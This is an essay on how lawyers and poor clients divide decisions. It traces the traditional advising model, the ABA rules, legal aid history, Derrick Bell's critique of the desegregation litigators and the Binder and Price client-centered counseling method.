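# Client-centered and rebellious lawyering as answers to lawyers' domination of poor clients

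## Who decides in a lawyer's office, and why poor clients are exposed

Client-centered lawyering and rebellious lawyering are two approaches, both developed in the United States, to how lawyers and clients should share the work and decisions in a case. Both owe much to legal aid, the free civil legal help that organizations give to people who cannot pay for a lawyer. From the 1970s, several people who had worked in legal aid reported that its lawyers often decided for their clients what the problem was and how it should end. One of them was the law teacher Gary Bellow, who did so in an influential 1977 article. The same year, David Binder and Susan Price set out client-centered counseling in a textbook, as a structured way of advising in which clients should make the decision in substance as well as in form. Rebellious lawyering, which the law professor Gerald López described in 1992, goes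 further by having lawyers treat clients and their communities as fellow problem-solvers.

### The traditional model

These writers wanted to replace what is called the traditional model of advising clients. *Client-Centered Counseling* (Dinerstein, 1990) describes a meeting under this model. The client arrives with some idea of his problem, and the lawyer asks the questions she needs to place it in a legal category. Later, in something close to a monologue, she tells him what she has done and what she recommends, sometimes with detailed reasons and sometimes with hardly any, and urges him to accept. In principle he still decides the goals of the case, but in practice he mostly agrees, because the lawyer controls how the choice is presented and does not expect him to contribute much to solving the problem.

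This portrait is a composite, but Dinerstein cites evidence that lawyers held this attitude. In a 1969 survey, most civil lawyers thought clients were generally unhelpful in finding solutions to legal problems. He also cites a practice manual whose author advised lawyers to send clients copies of the court papers, reasoning that clients probably wouldn't understand them but would at least know the lawyer was doing something.

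The serious case for leaving control with the lawyer rests on two main arguments, which the Australian legal scholar John Basten set out in *Control and the Lawyer-Client Relationship* (1981). Lawyers are trained to judge what will serve the client, which is why the client came to them. Because they are outside the trouble, they can also see it without the client's fear or anger. Basten quotes a leading Canadian lawyer who compared the client to a surgical patient, who may choose whether to have the operation but can't tell the surgeon how to perform it.

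The comparison between lawyers and surgeons is weaker than it looks. A lawyer's prediction of what a court will do is much less certain than a surgeon's diagnosis of a burst appendix, as Dinerstein argues, and many choices in a case depend on what the client values. Basten gives the example of a defense lawyer who assumes that jail is the worst outcome for a client. The client might prefer a short sentence to a heavy fine or a long probation, and the lawyer can't learn that from legal training.

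### What the professional rules require

The American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organization, drafts model codes of conduct, which bind lawyers in a state once the authorities there adopt them. Its older Model Code of Professional Responsibility divided decisions between lawyer and client in paragraph EC 7-7, which the University of Houston Law Center reprints as *Duty of the Lawyer to a Client*. Lawyers could decide alone on matters that neither affected the merits of the case nor substantially prejudiced the client's rights. Clients decided everything else, such as whether to accept a settlement in a civil case or give up an affirmative defense, which can defeat a claim even if the other side's facts are true.

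That grant of authority, though strongly worded, was only an aspiration, because "EC" stands for "ethical consideration," and the Code's ethical considerations were not binding. Its disciplinary rules, which were mandatory, were much vaguer. Dinerstein points to an exception that let a lawyer waive a client's right or position "where permissible," and observes that it could easily negate the duty it qualified.

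The ABA approved a replacement, the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on August 2, 1983 (*Matter of Arkansas Bar Ass'n*, Supreme Court of Arkansas, 1985). The division of decisions between lawyer and client was now in the binding text. Rule 1.2(a) requires a lawyer to abide by the client's decisions about the objectives of the representation and to consult the client about the means (*Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, American Bar Association, 2021). The client decides whether to settle and, in a criminal case, how to plead, whether to waive a jury trial and whether to testify.

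Clients nearly gained more authority under a 1980 draft, quoted by Dinerstein, that would have required lawyers to accept their decisions on both objectives and means. The adopted version requires lawyers only to consult clients about means, and it no longer lists waiving an affirmative defense among the client's decisions. Suppose a landlord sues a tenant for unpaid rent, and the condition of the apartment gives her an affirmative defense. The aspirational paragraph of the old Code left the decision to waive it to her, but under the Model Rule her lawyer can plausibly call that decision tactical.

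Much therefore depends on what counts as a means, which the drafters never settled. They conceded that sometimes nobody can draw a clear line in their original comment, which the Kansas 16th Judicial District still prints under *Rule 1.2*. The later comment, in the version the Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes publishes as *Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority Between Client and Lawyer*, expressly leaves disagreements about means unresolved. Under that comment, lawyer and client should look for a solution both can accept. If they fail and the disagreement is fundamental, the lawyer may withdraw; the client may discharge the lawyer.

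Lawyers' control over means can also give them control over decisions that are supposed to be the client's. Basten observed that most public defenders, whom the state pays to represent poor people accused of crimes, decided for themselves which cases to contest and which clients would have to plead guilty, because of scarce resources or for other reasons. A lawyer can dictate the plea without saying so, by refusing to run a particular defense.

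Criminal defendants have one firmer protection, from the Supreme Court's constitutional decisions. Teaching slides from the University of Houston Law Center compare two of them. In *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018), the defendant objected strenuously when his lawyer proposed to concede his guilt, and even tried to fire him. The lawyer conceded it anyway, and the Court held that overriding the client in this way requires a new trial. In *Florida v. Nixon* (2004), the client gave no response whenever his lawyer raised the same strategy, the lawyer went ahead, and the conviction stood. The decisions therefore protect a client who objects but do much less for one who is too confused or intimidated to answer.

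Scholars have disagreed about how much the Model Rules changed the balance of power between lawyer and client. Dinerstein reports that Maute read them as creating a joint venture between the two and that Gifford saw a solid rejection of paternalism, while Morris thought that, if anything, they moved power toward the lawyer. Dinerstein himself thinks the rules support client decision-making only at a level of generality that is "essentially meaningless." He adds that the duty to give broad, candid advice could contribute to lawyer domination, because the drafters ignored the chance that a lawyer would overreach. This seems right as a reading of the text, since a lawyer can consult her client about every step and obtain his signature on the settlement while still practicing the traditional model.

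### Paternalism, domination and autonomy

Paternalism is interference with a person's choice for that person's own good. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin's early and much-quoted definition, which Dinerstein adopts, refers to interference with someone's liberty of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* describes interference against a person's will, on the ground that it will leave them better off or protect them from harm, and includes the example of a physician who withholds information about a patient's condition. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a wider definition that includes interference with someone's decision-making, whether by an act or by an omission. This definition suits law offices better because lawyers seldom force clients to do anything, but a lawyer can interfere with a client's decision by not mentioning an option she thinks would be bad for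 the client.

Domination is one party's power to impose its choices on another who cannot easily object or leave. It often occurs together with paternalism, but either can occur without the other. A lawyer who steers a wealthy executive toward the prudent course for the executive's own good is being paternalistic, but isn't dominating him, because he can easily hire someone else. If a lawyer pushes a tenant into a settlement because the office is busy, rather than for the tenant's good, and the tenant has no way to resist, that is domination without paternalism.

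Critics of both usually appeal to autonomy, a person's capacity to choose and act according to her own plan of life. Dinerstein distinguishes two ways of understanding autonomy, following the ethicist James Childress, who took the distinction from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Autonomy can be a side constraint, a limit on what anyone may do to a person, whatever good might follow. It can also be a goal, something to bring about or increase, in which case a small violation now may be justified by more autonomy later.

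A creditor offers a debtor a repayment plan that would absorb his spare income for five years. The debtor would accept it, but his lawyer is sure that bankruptcy would leave him freer, so she considers not telling him about the offer. She has an argument for this if autonomy is a goal, because bankruptcy would give him more of it, but not if autonomy is a side constraint, because she would be taking a decision that was his.

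Defenders of the traditional model can treat autonomy as a goal and argue that the client will end up with more control over his life if the lawyer, as the expert, decides. Dinerstein replies that this violates autonomy as a side constraint, but that will not persuade anyone who rejects the constraint. His other replies don't depend on it. Paternalistic lawyers are apt to take a client's disagreement as proof that he doesn't understand, when he may have weighed things differently. Many decisions concern the client's wants and values, on which he is the expert. Lawyers also have interests that conflict with their clients', and are sometimes not very competent. These are reasons to doubt that letting the lawyer decide would increase the client's autonomy.

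### Legal aid, from charity to federal program

Most of the first people to offer organized legal aid in the United States were not lawyers. Building on the work of the historian Felice Batlan, Jeon (2022), in *Legal Aid Without Lawyers*, traces this aid to agencies that began in New York in 1863, Boston in 1878 and Chicago in 1885, staffed mostly by women without legal training. The staff listened to clients' stories for legal claims, advised clients, wrote letters to the other side and mediated. They faced few obstacles because what counted as practicing law was still unsettled.

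Lawyers then took over the field. In Boston, the city Jeon studied most closely, the Women's Educational and Industrial Union had been giving legal help for more than twenty years when lawyers opened the Boston Legal Aid Society in 1900. By the early 1920s the Union had left the field. Jeon argues that nonlawyers who settled disputes cheaply and to their clients' satisfaction threatened the profession's monopoly, so lawyers entered the market and redefined justice as something only a person trained in law could deliver. In her account, the service became less accessible and less attentive to what clients wanted. Her evidence is mostly the two organizations' annual reports, which she acknowledges they wrote partly to appeal to donors, so it is better evidence of how each organization saw its work than of how its clients fared.

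The lawyers' version stayed small for decades. Reginald Heber Smith, who ran the Boston society from 1913, argued in *Justice and the Poor* (1919) that the law had become too convoluted for anyone to use without a lawyer, so the bar should supply lawyers free. The country then had 41 legal aid organizations with about 60 lawyers in total, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Legal Services Corporation tackles the "justice gap"*. By April 1965, 247 offices handled civil matters, according to Pye's *The Role of Legal Services in the Antipoverty Program* (1966). They still accounted for less than 0.2 percent of the country's spending on legal services, and some authorities estimated that legal aid reached only about a tenth of the people who needed it.

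Federal money expanded legal aid in the 1960s. Under the Economic Opportunity Act of 1964, part of President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty, the government could pay 90 percent of the cost of approved local programs. In 1965 the new Office of Economic Opportunity began to build a national legal services program, which by 1968 had funded 250 local programs with more than 1,800 full-time lawyers, according to Harvard Magazine. These lawyers challenged laws as well as handling individual cases. The Supreme Court had heard only one case brought by a legal aid lawyer in the nearly 100 years before the program. Between 1965 and 1974 it considered 110 cases from the program's lawyers, who won 62 percent of them.

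Such success made enemies, notably Governor Ronald Reagan of California, where a federally funded network represented migrant farm workers against growers. In 1974 Congress moved the work to an independent body, the Legal Services Corporation, which aimed to give poor people access to justice but no longer to end poverty. The corporation makes grants to local organizations. In 1981 President Reagan tried to eliminate its funding, and it survived with a 25 percent cut. It was still the largest single funder of civil legal aid in 2017, though by then Congress barred its grantees from class actions, lobbying and many other activities.

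### What leaves a poor client exposed

A client who pays her lawyer has some control because she can stop paying. Dinerstein cites research which found that patients have less control over doctors than clients have over lawyers, partly because patients do not generally control the payment. By the same reasoning, a legal aid client is in roughly the same position as a patient, since a government or charity provides the money and sets some of the terms. Under the Minnesota comment, the terms on which a service is offered may limit what the lawyer will do. A federally funded office cannot bring a class action for a client even if she and her lawyer agree that she needs one.

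Heavy caseloads also give lawyers a reason to decide for their clients. By Pye's figures, the average full-time lawyer in 33 legal aid offices took on 1,678 new cases in 1964, and only 25 of the 70 offices that reported had fewer than 1,000 cases per lawyer. A lawyer who worked 2,000 hours a year and did nothing else could give each of those 1,678 cases about an hour and ten minutes. Pye chaired the board of a federally funded legal services project and had reason to stress how heavy the caseloads were, but even half that load would leave little time to find out what a client wants, and telling him what to do is quicker.

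Social distance makes it easier for a lawyer to skip the conversation with the client. Basten notes that the client in a criminal case often comes from a lower economic, educational and social background than the lawyer. He quotes the philosopher Richard Wasserstrom's complaint that professionals tend to see the client as more like an object than a human being, and more like a child than an adult. Wasserstrom was describing lawyers and clients generally, and Dinerstein also warns against treating the problem as one that affects only poor people, since a middle-class parent fighting a school system can be nearly helpless. Still, it is harder for a lawyer to talk down to a client who shares his schooling and manner.

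The lawyer also has relationships that will outlast the case. Basten lists several pressures on a lawyer that are of no concern to the client, including the opinions of officials with whom she must keep up working relations and the danger of offending other clients. He was writing about criminal defense, but the point also applies to a legal aid lawyer who meets the same landlords' attorneys and the same judge every week. She needs their goodwill for the next tenant, and may concede something in this tenant's case to keep it.

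This evidence shows that little prevented legal aid lawyers from overriding their clients, though it doesn't prove that they did. It also weakens the remedy the drafters of the Model Rules fell back on, the client's right to discharge the lawyer, because a poor client may be unable to find another. Herrera (2009), in *Rethinking Private Attorney Involvement through a "Low Bono" Lens*, reports that organizations funded by the Legal Services Corporation turned away about half of the eligible people who asked for help, and that lawyers dealt with fewer than one in five of the legal needs of low-income people. Private lawyers charged $200 to $350 an hour. Herrera describes Timothy Cook, a Minnesota man who fell behind on his mortgage during a long illness. Legal aid turned him away, the courthouse self-help center suggested that he find an attorney, and he did not find one in time to save his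 house.

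## Reports of lawyers overriding poor clients, 1976 to 1982

### Bellow's complaints about legal aid lawyers

The charge that legal aid lawyers overrode their clients came from Gary Bellow, a legal aid lawyer himself. According to Hostetler (1999), in *Transcription of the Oral History Interview with Gary Bellow*, he worked in the early 1960s at the Legal Aid Agency in Washington, D.C., the forerunner of the city's Public Defender Service. He later worked with California farmworkers and helped build university programs in which law students learn by representing clients. In August 1977 he published "Turning Solutions into Problems" in *Briefcase*, a magazine of the National Legal Aid and Defender Association that the lawyers he was criticizing were likely to read.

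According to Dinerstein's account of the article, Bellow complained that legal aid lawyers tended to process cases routinely, define clients' problems narrowly, impose solutions without meaningful discussion, and push clients into settling.

These habits reinforce each other. Suppose a tenant brings in an eviction notice. She stopped paying rent because the heat is broken, and she wants to stay in the building because her mother lives downstairs. A lawyer who sees such notices every day treats hers as a nonpayment case, gets her an extra month to move out, and urges her to sign the agreement. Once he has defined the problem as nonpayment, the heat and her mother seem irrelevant, there is little left to discuss, and an extra month looks like a good result. He has not lied to her or refused an instruction, and she signed the agreement herself.

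Bellow wanted lawyers to recognize that their work was political, to talk with clients about the political choices in their cases, and to educate clients so they could take a larger part. The tenant's lawyer, for example, might ask her whether her neighbors are cold too and whether she wants to act with them.

Bellow's article is the testimony of an experienced insider. Dinerstein reports no sample of offices or count of cases behind it, and he describes Bellow's complaints as assertions about what lawyers did "in the main." He adds that other observers had made similar complaints and that the problems had not gone away by 1990. Bellow was therefore probably not describing just a few bad offices, but these reports don't show how often clients left with results they had not chosen.

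### Listening to lawyers and clients talk

To find out how often lawyers overrode their clients, someone would have to sit in on their meetings, and researchers had seldom done so. *Obstacles to the Study of Lawyer-Client Interaction: The Biography of a Failure* reports that none of the earlier studies it reviews relied mainly on direct observation of lawyers with their clients. Even Rosenthal's 1974 study of client participation relied mostly on interviews. Neustadter, who later watched first consultations in six law offices in two states, says such work is rare because the law protects the privacy of these conversations and because there are economic, psychological and logistical barriers.

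The political scientist Carl Hosticka (1976) studied the subject in legal aid for his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Legal services lawyers encounter clients*. He approached it as "a study in street level bureaucracy," and he published on lawyer-client interviews in the journal *Social Problems* in 1979. Street-level bureaucracy, an idea associated with his adviser, Michael Lipsky, refers to public services whose front-line workers, such as teachers, police officers and welfare caseworkers, have wide discretion over the people they deal with but not enough time for them all. Such workers ration their attention and rely on routines. On this view, a lawyer who cuts a client short may have nothing against her and may simply be trying to get through the day's appointments.

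The university's catalogue entry for the thesis lists case studies of interviewing and the psychology of communication among its subjects. The entry gives no results, so it doesn't show how many interviews Hosticka studied, how often the lawyers interrupted or who chose the topics.

In a later study, *Challenge and control in lawyer-client interaction*, Bogoch examined one conversation in an Israeli legal aid office, including the interruptions and who controlled the topic. The lawyer used interruptions and topic control to display expertise and to keep the client from raising his standing in the exchange. The lawyer also defined the case to suit the organization rather than by what the client said he wanted. This resembles what Bellow described, but it is a single conversation in another country. Interruptions don't by themselves show domination, since a lawyer may interrupt to ask about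 a deadline that the client doesn't know she is about to miss. The mismatch between the client's stated wishes and the lawyer's version of the case is stronger evidence.

### Why routine took hold

By the 1970s, people were claiming that the federal legal services program had slipped back from reform into traditional legal aid, and that morale was low and turnover high among its lawyers. The sociologist Jack Katz studied poverty lawyers in Chicago during and after this change. The first two chapter titles of his book *Poor People's Lawyers in Transition* (Katz, 1982) suggest where he looked for an explanation: "Poor People's Conflicts and Lawyers' Work Problems" and one that begins "The Decline of Reform and the Emergence of Legal Aid."

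The library catalogue that lists these titles does not summarize his fieldwork, but the titles point to lawyers' working conditions rather than their characters. "Work problems" could mean that lawyers had too many cases, which the heavy caseloads that Pye recorded would support. It could also mean that lawyers found the cases dull or thought that nobody respected the work. Smaller caseloads would give an overloaded lawyer time to talk with clients but might do little for a bored one.

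### When the lawyer has a cause

The lawyers Bellow described paid too little attention to their clients. A lawyer can also override a client while working hard on her case, if he is using it to pursue a goal she doesn't share. We can call the first kind "override by routine", where the lawyer decides for the client because that is quicker or is how the office always does it. The second is "override by cause", where he decides for her because he is committed to an outcome, usually one he believes will benefit a whole group she belongs to.

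Early legal aid gave lawyers little room to override clients for the sake of a cause. *A Short History of Poverty Lawyers in the United States* (2020) describes how New York's Legal Aid Society, in the late nineteenth century, dealt with whatever problem each client brought in. It did not survey the poor community for its most pressing problems or ask whether the law offered a chance of systematic change. By contrast, lawyers who take up impact litigation, meaning lawsuits brought to change law or policy for a whole group, often begin with an idea of what the public interest requires and then look for clients who fit it.

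In *Serving Two Masters*, Derrick Bell (1976) argued that this had gone wrong in the lawsuits to desegregate American public schools. He had worked on those suits from 1960 to 1966 as a staff attorney at the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund (LDF). The LDF brought nearly all the school cases together with the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the country's leading civil rights organization, from which it had split in 1939. Their lawyers were not legal aid lawyers, and not all their clients were poor. But few of the families could have paid for a lawsuit against a school system, and hardly any other lawyers would take one.

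In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court held that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. Most Southern school boards refused to comply, so the two organizations had to sue district by district. Bell describes how they found their plaintiffs. A local attorney would speak to an NAACP branch about its members' rights, and interested parents signed forms authorizing him and the national staff to represent them. The national staff then wrote or approved the complaint. Plaintiffs could drop out at any time, but they did not direct the case, and most of their children had left school before it ended.

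The organizations made clear that they would not settle for improved schools that were still segregated. According to Bell, this caused no conflict in the early years, because Black parents and their lawyers both wanted segregation to end. He dismisses the Southern states' claims to the contrary as malicious.

He does describe an early case of his own, however. In 1961 a group of Black parents and leaders from rural Leake County, Mississippi, asked him for help. The school board had closed their elementary school, which the community had helped maintain and used as a meeting place, and was busing the children to another Black school across the county. The group wanted to sue to reopen their school. Bell told them that neither organization still brought cases to improve separate schools, but that they could probably get help if they wanted to desegregate the whole system. Everyone in the room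 knew that only a few Black attorneys in Mississippi would represent them, and only if a civil rights group paid. The group later agreed, and the suit was filed in 1963.

Bell thought he was giving them the best legal advice he could. He later wrote that it was hardly surprising that they hadn't rejected the rights he described, since nobody had argued the other side. Unlike Bellow's hurried lawyer, he listened to what they wanted and explained their rights in detail. But he offered help only with the lawsuit that his organization wanted to bring, and they could not get help elsewhere.

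### Boston, Detroit and Atlanta

By the 1970s, the lawyers usually sought racial balance, asking that each school's racial mix be within 10 or 15 percentage points of the whole district's. This was feasible in small districts, but in many big cities most pupils were by then Black and white families were leaving. In 1974 the Supreme Court also made it very hard to include the mostly white suburbs in a desegregation plan. Bell argues, mainly from three cases, that many Black parents in these cities cared more about better schools than about racial balance.

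In Boston, the first round of court-ordered busing had met with violence, and the NAACP's lawyers proposed still more busing between Black and poor white neighborhoods. Black community leaders didn't want to retreat after years of effort, but they wanted more emphasis on teaching quality and less busing into the most violent white districts. In February 1975, almost two dozen of them sent the judge a statement on behalf of a confederation of 46 local agencies. They saw no need to put up with the disruption of desegregation unless they were reasonably assured that their children would learn more.

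Bell attended a meeting at which the leaders tried to persuade the lawyers to include these priorities in the plaintiffs' plan. He reports that the lawyers listened respectfully and replied that a long line of court decisions limited what they could include. The plan the lawyers filed included few of the leaders' concerns. The judge ordered much less busing than the lawyers had asked for. He also set up parents' councils and arranged for 20 colleges and universities to work with the schools.

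In Detroit, where more than 70 percent of pupils were Black, the trial judge pointed out that the NAACP's formula produced strange results. It would count an elementary school that was 56 percent Black as identifiably white and one that was 85 percent Black as desegregated. Thousands of Black children would travel from one mostly Black school to another. The judge rejected the NAACP's plan in favor of one that emphasized educational reform. Detroit's mayor and school board president, both Black, praised the decision. The NAACP's general counsel, Nathaniel Jones, reportedly called it "an abomination."

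The sharpest conflict came in Atlanta, where the share of Black pupils rose from 32 percent in 1952 to 82 percent in 1974. Lawyers for the local NAACP branch agreed to a compromise in which the school board would fully desegregate its staff and appoint Black administrators, including the superintendent. In return, the plaintiffs would accept only limited desegregation of pupils. Several thousand of the people the suit represented signed petitions supporting the compromise. The national NAACP removed the branch president who had supported it, and LDF lawyers appealed on behalf of local Black residents who opposed it. The appeals court sent the case back on procedural grounds, then in 1975 upheld the finding that Atlanta had done enough to desegregate its schools.

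The Atlanta lawyers who made the deal were also civil rights lawyers, and the residents for whom LDF appealed were also members of the group. The case therefore involved disagreement within the group as well as conflict between lawyers and clients, and LDF, a national organization, sided with the members who shared its policy.

### Bell's explanation

Bell gives more weight to the lawyers' ideals than to their employers' instructions. "Idealism, though perhaps rarer than greed, is harder to control," he writes. For many civil rights workers, he argues, racially balanced schools had come to symbolize the country's whole commitment to equality, in housing and jobs as well as education. They feared that a retreat on busing would lead to other defeats. People who believe this tend to see a client who wants to compromise as mistaken or frightened.

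The organizations depended on middle-class donors, Black and white, whose money reinforced these ideals. The donors believed fervently in integration because it had worked well for people like them. Jack Greenberg, who ran LDF, acknowledged that contributors might ask for some cases and not others, but said that the lawyers seemed free, within broad limits, to follow their own ideas of what was right. This did not reassure Bell, because that freedom left clients unprotected whenever they disagreed with their lawyers.

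He also draws on the education scholar Ron Edmonds, who distinguished a lawyer's clients, for whom he sues, from his constituents, to whom he feels he must answer. Edmonds identified the constituents by asking whom the lawyers consulted when they set the goals of a case. He concluded that the constituents were white people and middle-class Black people who favored integration, while the mass of poorer Black parents were only clients. The distinction is also useful outside schools, since a legal aid lawyer may answer to a funder or a board that never meets the tenant.

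The rules on class actions made it harder for a dissatisfied client to be heard. In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the judgment binds them all. Courts had relaxed the requirements to help Black families. In *Potts v. Flax* (1963), a Texas school board argued that two parents had sued only for themselves, and one of them had testified that this was true. The appeals court treated the suit as a class action anyway, because otherwise the board might admit their children and keep everyone else segregated. This was a sensible response to an obstructive school board, but it also allowed judges to approve a class without asking whether its members agreed, and judges later did so often when the members were divided.

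Parents who disagreed could ask to join the case separately, but they needed a lawyer to do that, and courts were reluctant to let them in. A court that had already found that the original plaintiffs adequately represented the class had little reason to admit a new party. This could shut out parents on either side of the disagreement. In Norwalk, Connecticut, the group denied entry wanted more integration than the named plaintiffs did.

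Legal ethics gave clients little more protection. In 1956, Virginia made it a crime for an organization with no stake in a case to solicit clients for the lawyers it paid. Everyone understood that the state was trying to stop desegregation, and the Supreme Court struck the law down in *NAACP v. Button* (1963). Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented. The trial record contained an NAACP resolution that lawyers in education cases should accept nothing short of desegregation, and testimony that the state branch would not pay a lawyer who followed a client's wish to accept less. Some plaintiffs testified that they learned of their lawsuits long after the lawyers filed them. Harlan doubted that a lawyer in this position could advise a parent who preferred to wait or negotiate with undivided loyalty to that parent.

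Bell thinks both sides in *Button* were largely right about the facts. The suits served the public, and without them *Brown* would have gone unenforced, but the lawyers did make most policy decisions without consulting the plaintiffs. He doesn't want the decision reversed, because state legislatures would misuse the power that reversal would give them. He also sees little help in the professional code of the time, which told a lawyer to withdraw if outside pressure threatened his judgment. Withdrawal would leave a client who has no other lawyer worse off.

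### The lawyers' reply

Bell reports the lawyers' answers, partly from letters they wrote to him. J. Harold Flannery, who represented the plaintiffs in Boston, argued that *Brown* was about race, not the quality of education, and that the Constitution required the state to dismantle official segregation completely, whatever happened to test scores. Jones agreed that state-imposed segregation was an insult in itself. He thought it absurd to expect lawyers to poll every Black person before filing a suit, and pointed out that school boards did not poll their patrons before resisting one. His job was to make the NAACP's plans fit the Supreme Court's standards. In his view, accepting better schools in place of integration meant trading constitutional rights for a short-term advantage.

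Much of this is persuasive. A Black parent should not lose the right to get her child out of a segregated school because most of her neighbors would settle for something else. The lawyers also had a legal reason for caution. In 1973 the Supreme Court had refused to treat education as a constitutional right, and some lower courts took this to mean that judges could not order particular educational programs. A plan built around better teaching might have failed on appeal.

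The reply works better on whether a school system had broken the law than on what should be done about it. Whether Boston had segregated its schools did not depend on what parents wanted. But the courts in Boston and Detroit showed that there was more than one lawful remedy, and choosing between them meant weighing longer bus rides and the risk of violence against the benefits of integration. The parents and children would bear those burdens, so their views should have counted for a great deal. As Bell points out, Jones's argument gave these families no role even if most of them disagreed with him.

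Lawyers could reasonably have asked the parents what they wanted. Bell cites a 1969 federal case in New York in which each parent received a letter about the lawsuit and a questionnaire asking whether the parent wished to be represented by the plaintiffs and their lawyers. He suggests that schools could send such notices home with the children, and that judges could hold a hearing when class members objected or divide a class whose members wanted different things. Asking would have shown the lawyers and the judge that the parents were divided, though not what the lawyers should do about it.

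### Whether clients objected or fared worse

Bell's evidence that clients disagreed with their lawyers is much better than the evidence from the legal aid offices. The Boston statement and the Atlanta petitions are documents, and Bell was present at the Boston meeting. But he infers how widely people shared these views. Community leaders wrote the Boston statement, and the petitioners in Atlanta chose to sign, so neither shows what most parents thought. Jones disputed Bell's reading of parents' priorities, and Bell had no survey to support it. Bell was also a disappointed man by then. The New Republic's *For Whom the Bell Tolls* describes him as having supervised hundreds of school desegregation cases and come away with an overwhelming sense of failure.

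The absence of an objection is just as hard to interpret. When Virginia's lawyer asked the NAACP's executive secretary, Roy Wilkins, whether he knew of any plaintiff who had wanted something different from what their lawyer wanted, Wilkins said he knew of no specific case. That may have been true, but it may not show that plaintiffs agreed with their lawyers. The Leake County parents would have looked like willing plaintiffs to anyone who read the court file. We know they had come for something else only because Bell remembered the conversation and published it. The tenant who signs for an extra month would also look willing in the file, and her lawyer is less likely to write about what she wanted.

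It is even harder to tell whether clients fared worse. For the legal aid offices, this would require comparing clients whose lawyers pressed them to settle with similar clients who decided for themselves. Neither Dinerstein's summary of Bellow nor the catalogue entries for Hosticka and Katz mention such a comparison. Some of the pressured clients may have received the best result possible.

In the school cases, the evidence on results was mixed. Bell quotes a 1975 review that found little evidence of dramatic gains for children from racial mixing and some evidence of real stress, but he acknowledges that other researchers were more hopeful. In *Brown v. Board of Education and the Interest-Convergence Dilemma*, Bell (1980) later argued that the interests of Black and white Americans had coincided only briefly around the time of *Brown* and were now diverging, so integration was becoming less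 feasible. He suggested that concentrating on educational improvement might serve Black children better, but this was a forecast that he could not yet support with results.

Bell doesn't dwell on the fact that the civil rights organizations failed to get the plans they wanted in Boston, Detroit and Atlanta. The courts ordered or approved plans closer to what local leaders had asked for. So his three main cases show lawyers trying to override many of the people they represented, but they don't show children living under the plans the lawyers wanted. The clear harm to those people was that they had no lawyer to argue for what they wanted, and in Boston they had to write to the judge themselves.

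## Client-centered counseling, 1974 to 1990

### Rosenthal's injury claimants

In *Lawyer and Client: Who's in Charge?* (1974), the lawyer Douglas Rosenthal had already compared the results of active and passive clients, though not poor ones. He studied people in New York City who had claimed compensation for injuries, and contrasted the traditional model with a participatory one, in which the client shares in the decisions and tries to get the outcome he wants.

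Injury lawyers usually work for a contingent fee, a share of whatever the client recovers. Flood (2008) notes in *Who's Lawyer Who's Client* that this rewards them for settling early. Suppose the fee is a third. A lawyer who settles for $9,000 after ten hours earns $3,000, or $300 an hour. If another fifty hours would raise the settlement to $15,000, her fee rises to $5,000 but her hourly pay falls to about $83. The client would be $4,000 better off, but the lawyer may prefer to spend those hours on new cases.

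According to Dinerstein's summary, Rosenthal tested whether participation helped clients by examining 60 fairly serious cases in which the client had recovered at least $2,000, all in 1968. He looked for four signs of participation: seeking good medical care, telling the lawyer about a special concern, making follow-up demands for attention, and getting a second legal opinion. A panel of three experienced negligence lawyers and two insurance adjusters assessed the results from files with some identifying details removed. By the panel's standards, 75 percent of the active clients got good results, compared with 41 percent of the passive ones.

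This is a problem for defenders of the traditional model, but it does not show that clients should make the decisions, because none of Rosenthal's four signs measures who decided. Some of the lawyers had badly neglected their cases. One client's lawyers greatly underestimated his claim and did not meet him until the morning of the trial. Dinerstein thinks the most likely explanation is that active clients forced their lawyers to pay at least minimal attention. The sample also left out anyone who recovered less than $2,000, so it would not include an active client who turned down an offer and then lost at trial.

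We can learn even less about poor clients from the study. Rosenthal's claimants were relatively well off, and finding a good doctor or a second lawyer is much harder without money. A legal aid lawyer, unlike an injury lawyer, doesn't risk losing a fee by ignoring a persistent client. And if persistence works by getting a client more of the lawyer's time, then in an office with a thousand cases per lawyer, a tenant who calls every day may do better only because the lawyer doesn't get to another tenant's case.

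### From poverty law to the law school clinic

Concern about how lawyers treated poor clients reached the law schools when poverty lawyers went to teach there. According to Dinerstein, many supporters of the client-centered approach had worked in legal services or public interest law before they became clinical teachers, who supervise students representing clients. They brought ideas like those in a 1970 article by Stephen Wexler, who argued that a lawyer for poor people should do nothing for clients that the clients could do themselves or learn to do.

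Before he began teaching, David Binder spent nine years in private practice and about a year as director of litigation at the Western Center on Law and Poverty in Los Angeles, where Gary Bellow had helped to hire him. In 1970 he went to the University of California, Los Angeles, to start a clinical program. Binder (2001), in *Transcription of Oral History Interview with David Binder*, recalled that the dean then asked him what clinical education was and why the school had hired him.

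Binder's students represented poor people, including some in the dependency court, which handles cases of child abuse and neglect. These clients faced very hard decisions, and Binder realized that he had no clear idea who should make them or why. In private practice, he had not told senior executives what to do. When one client wrote a million-dollar check as a down payment on a film studio's land, it never occurred to Binder to advise him whether the purchase was a good risk. He began to wonder whether his students felt free to instruct their clients only because the clients were poor. However, he also remembered telling middle managers in private practice that they had better take a deal.

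Susan Price, a doctoral student in psychology who helped with Binder's class, gave him a reason for the executives' treatment that also applied to poor clients. A legal decision affects parts of a client's life that have nothing to do with law, and the client knows those parts far better than the lawyer. Binder and Price also learned from community volunteers who played clients in practice interviews. The volunteers reported afterward whether the student had seemed hostile or too directive, but often couldn't say why.

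By 1987, according to a count that Dinerstein cites, 94 law schools had adopted their 1977 textbook, *Legal Interviewing and Counseling: A Client-Centered Approach*.

### The method applied to an eviction

Binder and Price designed their method for people deciding whether to go to court. Suppose the tenant who stopped paying rent because her heat was broken, and whose mother lives downstairs, takes her eviction notice to a legal aid lawyer who follows their book.

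They begin with an interview in three stages. In preliminary problem identification, the tenant explains what is wrong and what she hopes for, which is to stay and to have heat. In the chronological overview, she goes through events in order, from the first cold night to the notice. The lawyer uses active listening, repeating back what she has told him and how she seems to feel about it, so that she knows he has understood. In the last stage, theory development and verification, he asks narrower questions to find out which legal arguments the facts support, such as whether she told the landlord about the heat and whether she can prove it. He gives only brief advice at this point because he still has to check the law and the facts.

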